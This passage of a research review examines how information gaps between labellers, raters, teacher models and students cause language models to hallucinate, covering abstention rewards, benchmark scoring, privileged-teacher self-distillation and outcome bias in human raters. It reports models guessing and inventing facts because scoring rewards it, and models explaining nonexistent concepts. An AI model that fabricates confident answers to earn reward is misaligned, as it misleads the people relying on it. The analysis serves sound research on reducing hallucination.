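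Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early, which doesn't require finding out which facts are new to the model. If they do sort the facts, they shouldn't keep only the ones the model knows best, because it learned more from facts it got right some of the time.

### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, come closer to Schulman's claim. They start from what a model can learn from questions it has no basis for answering. It can't easily learn each answer, but it can learn what the answers to such questions are usually like. Its best single response to all of them is

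P_unf = the P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the label or reward rule for example i, and L is the training loss. P_unf doesn't depend on the question. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

One experiment trained Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions and changed only the unfamiliar examples. One model's unfamiliar questions had labels spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the other's were labelled half B and half C. Both models gave mostly correct answers to familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four options, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

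On trivia questions, they compared three ways of labelling:

- the correct answer to every question
- the correct answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones
- the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random

As questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second said "I don't know" more often. The third model, the control that Wee and Baghdadi's experiment lacked, abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. To teach a model when to abstain, "I don't know" labels have to be on questions that this particular model can't answer, however many labels there are.

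### Working out when a guess pays

Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 under one scheme and 0 under the other. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

on average. A blind guess among four options has p = 0.25 and is worth −1.75. That beats abstaining at −3, so a model under the harsher scheme should always guess. If abstaining earns 0, the blind guess loses, and answering pays only when 5p − 3 is above zero, which means a confidence above 60%.

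Developers can set the threshold anywhere by choosing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above (a + 3)/5, so a reward of −1 would put the threshold at 40%. Any reward above −1.75 makes abstaining better than a blind guess among four options.

As the arithmetic predicts, models trained with a reward of −3 for abstaining guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, while those trained with a reward of 0 abstained. Nobody had to work out in advance which questions the model could answer, because the reward rule was the same for every question and the model's own success rate supplied that information.

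### Where the guessing starts and why it lasts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for versions of two separate claims, that imitation causes hallucination and that scoring keeps it going.

Their account of the cause begins before any labeller is involved. The people who wrote the pretraining text knew the birthdays they mentioned, so a model that learns to predict the text is already imitating better-informed people. Suppose that all the text is true. The model can still go wrong, because no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues show this by turning any text generator into a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge accepts a statement if the generator gives it a high enough probability. A model that makes few errors when it writes would then also be good at telling true birthdays from false ones, which it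 can't be for birthdays it has never seen. In symbols,

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities a model gives and how often things turn out to be true. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they put a figure on it. If a share s of the N training examples are facts that appear exactly once, the error rate is very likely to be at least

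s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

since each person has 364 wrong birthdays. Kalai and colleagues' summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. That holds only for enormous amounts of data. With δ at zero, the formula guarantees about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) has a title that is easy to misread. Its theorem concerns models fitted to text, and a developer can change a model's behaviour afterwards. The simplest proof that hallucination is avoidable is a program that looks questions up in a database and says "I don't know" when it finds no answer.

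Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of guessing on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On such tests, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but perhaps less than for a fair answer with made-up details. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so a target of 75% means a penalty of 3. Kang and colleagues' more lenient scheme applies the same rule on a different scale. Its scores of +2 and −3 are equivalent to +1 and −1.5, which corresponds to a target of 60%.

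A benchmark affects a model only if developers train towards it or use it to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues reasonably assume that developers do this, but they don't measure how much it matters inside any company. In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show what such a developer would see. They added a simple safeguard to four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The score in the last two columns is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with the scoring rule stated in the question.

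| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with safeguard | Score alone | Score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduces errors in all four models. A developer who uses the stated rule would adopt it for each model, but one who looks only at accuracy would reject it every time.

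Telling the models the rule was not enough to make them follow it. They abstained more as the penalty for an error rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

### Errors in spite of knowledge

Both accounts so far concern facts the model lacks, but Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models can also err when they know the relevant facts. They gave models from four companies descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight set-ups. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the decisive facts.

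When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. They presumably know that a car wash requires a car, but short distances and walking appear together so often in text that the association overrides this knowledge. A developer who checked a model's knowledge one fact at a time would conclude that it could answer correctly, so labels sorted by what a model knows can't fix this kind of error.

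### Abstention in 2026

Some rankings now penalise wrong answers but not declining to answer. One is an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which runs from −100 to 100 and rewards right answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the index appeared in late 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

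Fable 5.1 was also the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, then Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong and declined 10%. It still guessed at roughly two thirds of the questions it couldn't get right. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon, whose accuracy was no higher than 66%, got at most about 12% wrong and declined at least 22%. It ranked first with fewer right answers because it was better at declining to answer, and rewarding that is the change in incentives that Kalai and colleagues asked for. Part of the overall rise since 2025 comes from models knowing more.

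A low hallucination rate is less impressive on its own. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. A model can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question it can't answer, or by declining almost every question. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks open models about concepts that don't exist, found that the models that abstained most on these also tended to abstain more on real concepts. Models gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. They could often recognise an invented concept and still explained it when the question assumed it existed.

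Abstaining often and judging one's own answers well are also separate abilities. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, put 3,000 questions to 14 models. Some questions were about invented things, others about events after the model's training, obscure facts or values missing from a supplied document. The models' combined scores for restraint and calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could find information that a document did contain. Models that abstained more often were not reliably better at estimating how likely their answers were to be right, but with only 14 models the study could easily have missed a moderate link. It also excluded responses where the model had reasoned first, so it may understate what current models can do.

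### Which remedies need to see the model's knowledge?

The proposed remedies differ in what somebody has to find out.

| Remedy | About the model | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the model, then write labels | Which questions it can answer | The correct answers |
| Give abstention a better reward than an error | Nothing | Whether each answer is right |
| Reward accurate statements of confidence | Nothing | Whether each answer is right |
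| Make the reward model cautious | Which claims the reward model can't judge | The truth about its training examples |

Probing closes the information gap directly. Developers ask the model each question before they label it, and write "I don't know" where it fails. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a recent use of this method. But knowledge comes in degrees. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a developer who asks once, as Wee and Baghdadi did, has a 30% chance of labelling it "I don't know" and teaching the model to withhold something it mostly knows. Repeating the question reduces that risk, but collecting 170 answers per fact takes a lot of computing. The labels also fit only the model that developers probed, at that stage of its development. A larger successor trained on the same labels would learn to decline questions it can answer.

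Rewarding abstention avoids these problems because the model draws on its own knowledge, but the model first needs examples of abstaining. Goldberg points out that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, and suggests teaching the phrase by imitation before using reinforcement learning to teach when to use it. Schulman also proposed dividing the training this way. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that several training methods now give separate rewards to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and criticises evaluations for not making the same distinction.

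The model may not need to be seen, but the truth does. Suppose raters use Kang and colleagues' lenient scheme and accept a share m of wrong answers as right. Answering is then worth

2p + (1 − p)(5m − 3).

A penalty for errors teaches a model to abstain when unsure only if raters catch enough of the errors. Suppose the penalty is set so that, when raters catch every error, answering is worthwhile only above 60% confidence. Wen and colleagues' hurried readers accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it. At 41%, the threshold falls to about 32%. At 65%, answering always earns more expected reward than abstaining, even if the model is certain to be wrong.

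A yes-or-no choice about answering also discards information. A model can instead state how confident it is and lose (q − y)² points, where q is its stated probability of being right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. This is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%, so it does best by stating its true chance. Under this rule alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and lose nothing. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this, because the best average reward for a question becomes p², which rises with p, the chance of being right.

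Long answers are harder, because one biography may contain thirty claims. Schulman noted that raters usually only rank two answers, which gives the model little information about how much better one is or which claim made the difference. Reward models have gaps in their knowledge too. Kang and colleagues found that they also respond to unfamiliar claims with a default, rating them as correct if the unfamiliar examples in their training data were all correct, and as false if those examples were all false.

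When a reward model doesn't recognise a claim, scoring it generously does more harm than scoring it cautiously. A generous reward model gives full marks to an invented award in the biography of an obscure chemist, and the learner finds that inventing facts is rewarded. Kang and colleagues therefore train reward models to avoid overestimating what they don't recognise. On biographies and plots of books and films, models trained with these reward models wrote factual answers more reliably than models trained with ordinary ones. The reward model doesn't have to know what the learner knows. But if the learner knows of a real award that the reward model has never come across, a cautious score penalises the truth. The learner then does better to leave the award out, which is another case of overjustification, here with a model as the rater.

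## A teacher model that has read the solution

A human labeller and a language model differ in many ways besides what each knows about one question, so it is hard to tell how much of a bad lesson comes from the information gap. On-policy self-distillation, a training method from early 2026, removes most of the other differences because the student and teacher are copies of one model, with the same abilities and general knowledge at the start. The student tries to solve a problem, and the teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, scores every word of the attempt.

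### One model in two roles

Robert and Qader (2026) review the method and its steps in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. The student reads the problem and writes an attempt. At each point in the attempt, the teacher reads the problem, the solution and the attempt so far, and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

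Suppose the student has just made an arithmetic slip and gives the word "Wait" a 10% chance of coming next. A teacher that can compare the slip with the solution might give the word a 60% chance. Training would then make the student more likely to stop and check.

One version of the loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c, y_<t) ).

x is the problem, y_<t is the attempt before position t, and c is whatever only the teacher can read. π_θ is the model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The sum adds up this mismatch over the whole attempt. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed and adjusts only the student's. Some versions put the teacher's probabilities first in the KL, and some use a related measure.

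If c were empty and nothing else changed, the loss would start at zero and the student would have nothing to learn. So in the basic set-up, everything the student learns at first comes from the information gap.

The method is attractive because the teacher gives feedback on each token, which makes credit assignment easier than in ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, where a whole answer gets one reward. Robert and Qader report that the original version used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

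### What a model writes when it can see the solution

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first examined how the extra information changes a model's writing. They chose 100 maths problems that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model then answered them with different amounts of help, and they counted how often it used ten words that usually express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

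| What the model could read besides the problem | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model wrote less when it had the full solution because it had less to work out. It also used doubt words less often, at fewer than 5 per thousand tokens compared with about 14 when unaided.

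Kim and colleagues then examined how training on these confident answers affects the model. They trained one copy on 800 correct answers the model had written without help, and another on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view. They tested both copies, without showing them any solutions, on three US mathematics competitions and a standard set of 500 problems.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
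|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unaided correct answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

The training answers were all correct, so checking them for errors would not have predicted the collapse in the last row. They worked as answers only because the model had the solution in its prompt.

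The experiment doesn't show which missing part caused the damage. The guided answers were about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so they lacked much of the intermediate working as well as expressions of doubt.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

Copying finished answers is cruder than self-distillation, in which the teacher comments on what the student wrote. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained models with self-distillation and compared them with models trained by GRPO, which rewarded only correct final answers.

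GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 from 54.7 to 56.0 and made it express doubt slightly more often. Self-distillation with the full solution cut performance on the same test by about 40%. Leaving the reasoning out of the teacher's solution made the drop smaller, but the student still performed worse than before training. Qwen3-8B, a model with an optional "thinking" mode for long written reasoning, lost about 12% with that mode on. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost about 46%.

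One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. Both trained versions of the DeepSeek model worked out that the two digits in each column add up to 9. The self-distilled version then multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It had already derived that the top row's digits must add up to 8, but didn't apply this condition when counting. The GRPO version applied it and got the correct answer, 45. Trying 000 in the top row would have revealed the mistake, because the columns would then add up to only 27.

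To test whether losing the doubt words causes harm, Kim and colleagues changed GRPO to penalise all ten, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that the loss of doubt contributes to the damage. But words such as "check" and "likely" also have ordinary uses in a solution, and penalising any ten common words might do some harm. A second run that penalised equally common neutral words would separate the two effects.

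Telling the teacher to sound less certain helped only a little. When the researchers asked it to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, its doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, still far below the 182.5 it used when it had not seen the solution. A student trained with this teacher did slightly better than one trained with the original teacher, but its performance still dropped substantially.

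### Why the same method helped in chemistry

Earlier work had found that self-distillation raised scores on chemistry questions while shortening the answers. Kim and colleagues think the chemistry and maths results differed because the chemistry test was more like its training data. The chemistry collection has 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as calculating a molecular weight, and researchers trained models on 90% of them and tested on the rest. A student model that has learned to calculate molecular weights can apply the same procedure to another molecule, so it gains little from hesitating. The maths models trained on about 14,000 varied problems and were tested on unfamiliar ones.

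An experiment that varied the number of maths problems used in training supports this explanation. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly raised scores on those problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored lower than GRPO even in training. On new competition problems, self-distillation did the most harm when the training set was smallest. A developer who tested only on familiar problems would therefore have seen the best results where the student's general ability had declined most.

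### The part of the lesson that survives averaging

As in the fork-in-the-road example, the student learns an average of what its teacher would do after reading each possible solution. This explains how a student can pick up the teacher's confidence without the information behind it.

Suppose a student can continue with method A or method B. Without help, it gives each a 40% chance and gives "Wait" the remaining 20%. A teacher whose solution uses A gives A 96%, and B and "Wait" 2% each. A teacher whose solution uses B swaps the figures for A and B. If the student can't tell which solution applies, its best match is the average of the two teachers, which is 49% for A, 49% for B and 2% for "Wait". Matching that average teaches the student nothing about which method works, but cuts the chance that it pauses to check from 20% to 2%.

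Hossain and colleagues prove that, for the version of the loss that puts the teacher first, the averaged student is at least as uncertain as its teachers are on average. It can still be much less uncertain than before training. Kim and colleagues measured the DeepSeek model's average uncertainty about the next token at 0.385 without a solution and 0.218 with one. After self-distillation, the student's average uncertainty without a solution was 0.248. These figures come from different sets of answers, but their order matches the averaging argument.

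Hossain and colleagues tested how much the teacher's performance depends on the solution by cutting off a student's attempts partway and letting the model continue them. When the original attempt had failed, Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer from 77% of the cut-off points if it could see the solution and 37% if it couldn't. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher therefore has a large advantage mainly where the student is going wrong, and much of its advice there relies on the solution, which the student can't see. About 70% of the attempts in ordinary self-distillation never reach a correct answer, mostly because they run out of space.

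A maths problem differs from the fork because its solution follows from the problem, so a sufficiently capable student could work out what the teacher was given. Hossain and colleagues note that their proof concerns information the student hasn't recovered. The student might recover it by trying a method, noticing a contradiction and starting again, but the teacher has no need to do this.

In robotics and control, this problem is called the imitation gap. A learner with a memory can sometimes close the gap if the teacher gives it feedback on the learner's own mistakes. Self-distillation provides that feedback, but it can also train the learner to stop making the checks that would reveal the hidden fact.

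### Is unequal information the cause?

In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a well-informed teacher's lead over its student comes partly from greater ability, which the student can acquire, and partly from extra information, which it can't. They call confusing the two "privilege illusion". Their main teacher is a larger model than the student, so both contribute to its lead.

The researchers tried giving hints to the teacher alone, the student alone, or both. Giving them to only one side helped a little at first, but performance later fell and the student's outputs became less varied. Giving them to both sides prevented the decline, but the student improved less than it did with no hints.

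Yu and colleagues therefore use the hints to decide which tokens to teach. For each token, they give both models the hint and measure

A = | log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token) |.

Since both models have the same information, a large gap suggests a difference in ability. The student therefore learns more strongly from the teacher at that token and gets a lighter correction at other tokens. In a separate test without this method, leaving out the 20% of tokens with the largest gaps roughly halved the gain from the first 100 training steps. Leaving out a random 20%, or the 20% with the smallest gaps, made little difference. The full method beat ordinary training from a larger teacher by an average of 7.5 points for language models and 6.0 for models that also process images.

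Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, study models that teach themselves. They count "wrong claims", in which a student asserts an answer without support and builds a derivation as if it already knew it. Across five model sizes, wrong claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers during self-distillation, while the average competition score fell from 59.56 to 53.24.

Wu and colleagues then kept the teacher the same but added the student's finished attempt to the student's prompt during training, so that both had a complete answer to read. Late in training, the student made 45% fewer wrong claims than under ordinary self-distillation, and its average score was 6.22 points higher.

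This shows that the mismatch matters, but not that matching teaches the student much, since adding 6.22 to 53.24 only brings the models back to about 59.5, where they started. The teacher and student also read different answers, because the teacher had the correct solution and the student had only its own attempt. The training acted on a student that could see a finished answer, so it may have done less damage partly because it had less effect on the student when it couldn't see one.

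The full method combines this matched training with the original kind and also uses the student's attempts to guide how the model handles the correct solutions. On six tests with Qwen3-4B, it averaged 57.34, compared with 55.34 for ordinary self-distillation and 54.46 for the untrained model. Yu and colleagues' method averaged 53.49 in the same comparison, below the untrained model. This may be because their method was designed for a larger teacher, but the results for the two methods based on unequal information still don't support each other very well.

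### Teachers with the wrong solution

He, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*. They think a teacher with a solution works as a "thinking switch". Moving the student towards the teacher makes the student reason less, and moving it away makes it reason more, whatever the solution contains.

Qwen3 models trained to match the teacher directly began giving shorter answers, and their scores fell, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But the original self-distillation method also caps how much each possible token can add to the loss. With a very low cap, scores rose, and the student moved further from the teacher throughout training.

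The cap can reverse the lesson. Suppose the next word is either "Wait" or "So". The student gives "Wait" 40%, and the teacher gives it 20%. Without a cap, training lowers the student's figure towards 20%. A cap near zero removes the pull towards "So", the word that the teacher rates more highly than the student does. He and colleagues show that training then acts as if the target for "Wait" were

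0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The teacher gave "Wait" a lower probability than the student did, and the student becomes more likely to write it.

He and colleagues then trained students to diverge from the teacher. On AIME 2024, the three models' scores rose from 14.4%, 23.1% and 27.1% to 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8%. A stronger version of this method, using solutions to unrelated problems, reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. The unrelated solutions also changed the teacher's probabilities in much the same way as the correct ones. Among tokens that both noticeably affected, more than 91% had their probabilities move in the same direction.

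These gains probably come from recovering abilities that the models already had. He and colleagues kept the Qwen3 models' thinking mode off throughout. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the same three models scored 51.5%, 73.0% and 75.1% before any extra training, presumably because they were allowed to reason at length. Pushing a student away from its teacher also needs a stopping point. In the stronger version with correct solutions, answers grew longer until they all hit the length limit, and scores fell to zero.

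Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also found that giving the teacher a solution to a different problem can work better than giving it the correct one. Qwen3-8B averaged 35.6 on four maths tests before training, 59.5 after training with correct solutions and 67.6 after training with solutions to other problems. This experiment used the same very low cap as He and colleagues', so the student may have improved by moving away from both teachers. The result doesn't show that an unrelated solution makes a teacher worth imitating.

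A separate comparison suggests that a correct solution adds little even when the student can learn something else from the teacher. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with thinking mode on and a student that wrote its training attempts with it off, so the two differed even without a solution. Training raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 1.80 points with no solution, 1.67 with another problem's answer, and 3.10 with a polished correct solution. The 1.3-point gain from the polished solution over no solution is not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of help they tried.

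In a different model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added two points over training without a solution at the halfway mark, so the content sometimes matters. But when students wrote their training attempts with thinking mode on, the same kinds of help lowered both models' scores. Those attempts contain a lot of the searching and checking that a teacher with a solution tends to discourage.

The two explanations are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Hossain and colleagues found that a correct solution greatly improved the teacher's ability to rescue a failed attempt, while an unrelated solution didn't help, so the teacher does gain useful knowledge from the correct one. The student has trouble learning that knowledge because it depends on the particular solution, but easily learns the teacher's confident style, which is much the same for any solution. The teacher writes in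 that style because it has information the student lacks, though the particular answer it was given may matter very little.

A more direct test would train students towards the teacher without a cap, with thinking mode on, and compare correct solutions with unrelated ones. If both were equally harmful, the confident style would be the main cause. If the correct solutions did more harm, then knowing the particular answer would matter too.

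### Choosing what the teacher sees

The simplest remedy is to show the teacher less. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced each solution with one of three kinds of short hint. The first named a method or theorem, the second described a way to look at the problem, and the third gave only the problem's category. They also tried showing the teacher only the final answer. The table gives average scores on three competitions.

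| Model | Untrained | Full solution | Method | Way of looking | Category | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.93 | 43.89 | 40.83 | 42.78 | 43.61 | 42.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.28 | 63.43 | 64.07 | 64.81 | 64.63 | 63.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.13 | 66.67 | 68.24 | 66.85 | 67.22 | 66.76 |

The best hint beat the full solution by a modest 1.39 points for the 4B model and 1.57 for the 8B model, but the smallest model did best with the full solution. Each score is the highest of eight measured during training, chosen separately for each competition, so the scores are higher than a developer could expect in practice.

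The category hint contains almost nothing about how to solve the problem, yet it did about as well as the full solution or better. Tian and colleagues' teacher also had thinking mode on, while the student wrote with it off. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, much of the gain may therefore have come from the difference in modes, and the hints may simply have interfered with that gain less than the full solution did.

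Robert and Qader suggest a more general rule from robotics, that extra information helps only if the student could recover it when working alone. In one example, a driving program that is given the exact positions of everything around it teaches another program that has only a camera. This works because the positions are mostly visible in the camera's picture.

For maths and programming, they favour hints, plans, error messages and comments on the student's own mistakes. In one study they describe, another model copied the correct steps of a student's attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students scored 5.27 points higher when their teacher had read this corrected attempt than when it had read the standard solution. The standard solution changed the teacher's advice at every token, including the correct ones, while the corrected attempt changed it mainly where the student had gone wrong.

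The rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance. A student can work out the category of a problem much more easily than the whole solution, yet the smallest model learned slightly more from the full solution. Robert and Qader say the evidence only partly supports their ranking of kinds of information.

Hossain and colleagues keep the same loss but change which attempts the student trains on. Their method samples eight attempts per problem, keeps the shortest correct one for training, and gives the teacher another attempt at the same problem, usually one that failed. Students scored 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points higher than the untrained models at the three sizes, compared with gains of 3.05, 1.98 and 0.14 from ordinary self-distillation.

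This method needs only final answers instead of full solutions, but for the smallest model it generated about sixteen times as much text. The student also learns nothing from problems it never solves. Robert and Qader cite another study that found a teacher's feedback is most useful on mistaken attempts, so discarding them may remove some of the most useful training examples.

Most of these comparisons are too close to show which remedy is best. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by over three points, and Robert and Qader report that repeated runs of the same model can differ by up to 15 points. Most of the experiments also used Qwen models, whose scores can rise even after training on random rewards. These effects could explain a difference of one or two points between hints, but not a fall as large as the one from 54.79 to 20.21 in Kim and colleagues'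 experiment.

### People with an answer key

All of these teachers were models, so the results don't measure what happens when a person rates or demonstrates with an answer key. But the averaging argument doesn't depend on whether the teacher is a model or a person. If people write worked solutions with the key beside them, they will probably leave out the wrong turns and the checks, and a student that copies them will learn to leave them out too.

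A person who scores finished answers gives much less detailed feedback than these teachers, which rated every possible next token. The risk is greater if the person scores each step. A rater who knows from the key that a step is correct may treat a check of that step as padding, even though the check was sensible for a student without the key. Researchers could measure this by giving the key to half of the raters, asking all of them to score the same reasoning, and comparing the two groups' scores for steps that express doubt or check earlier work. Training a student on each set of scores would then show whether the difference matters.

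Having the answer key doesn't have to cause this problem. GRPO uses a key only to mark the final answer, and the DeepSeek model kept its habit of checking. The 800 unaided answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were also all correct, and training on them did little harm. People who write demonstrations could likewise solve each problem without the key, then use it to discard wrong solutions.

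## Raters who know how a decision turned out

A student could in principle work out what is in an answer key, but a rater who scores a decision after the event may know a result that nobody could have predicted, because it depended on luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can set aside their knowledge of the result.

### The same operation with two endings

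In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

Twenty students rated this and other medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions told them to judge the decision itself and the quality of thinking behind it. Across seven matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed one higher in 9%. The rest were ties, often because students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

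Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided the memory problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case.

| Study | Who chose the operation | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
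| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap was 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original. The change in design probably explains part of the increase.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found a similar gap, with average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. Its printed wording suggests that the failed operation carried a 2% risk of death and the successful one 8%, in which case people gave the lower rating to the safer decision.

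A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the rater doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. To rule out this explanation, Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, and told 40 people that the chooser knew nothing more than they did. One man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing the gamble scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

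In their last experiment, the outcome outweighed evidence of good judgement. A student drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, where red won $20, and then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Switching makes sense after a loss, because a loss suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a win. Yet of 29 people who read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of 29 who read that the student had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

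### Why instructions don't remove the bias

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the first group of students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes should probably or definitely not count, and they too gave higher ratings after success than after failure (1.71 against 0.96). A developer therefore can't assume that raters think outcomes shouldn't count, or that those who think so will ignore outcomes when they rate.

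Part of the difficulty is hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He told people how an uncertain situation had ended and asked what probability others, who didn't know the ending, would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities the others actually gave. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) used the term "curse of knowledge" for the wider problem that people who know something find it hard to reproduce the judgement of someone who doesn't.

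Hindsight bias can't fully explain the surgery ratings, because the case description includes the risk. In ordinary rating work, where nobody states the odds, a rater may show both biases, first thinking a failure was easier to predict than it was and then marking the decision down further because it failed.

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for spotting bias in news writing, lists "they should have known" among the signs of hindsight bias, but it doesn't flag a retrospective that describes how uncertain things were at the time. The same distinction applies to a rater's comments. "The log showed two timeouts before you chose this tool" refers to information the learner could have used, while "you should have known" may not.

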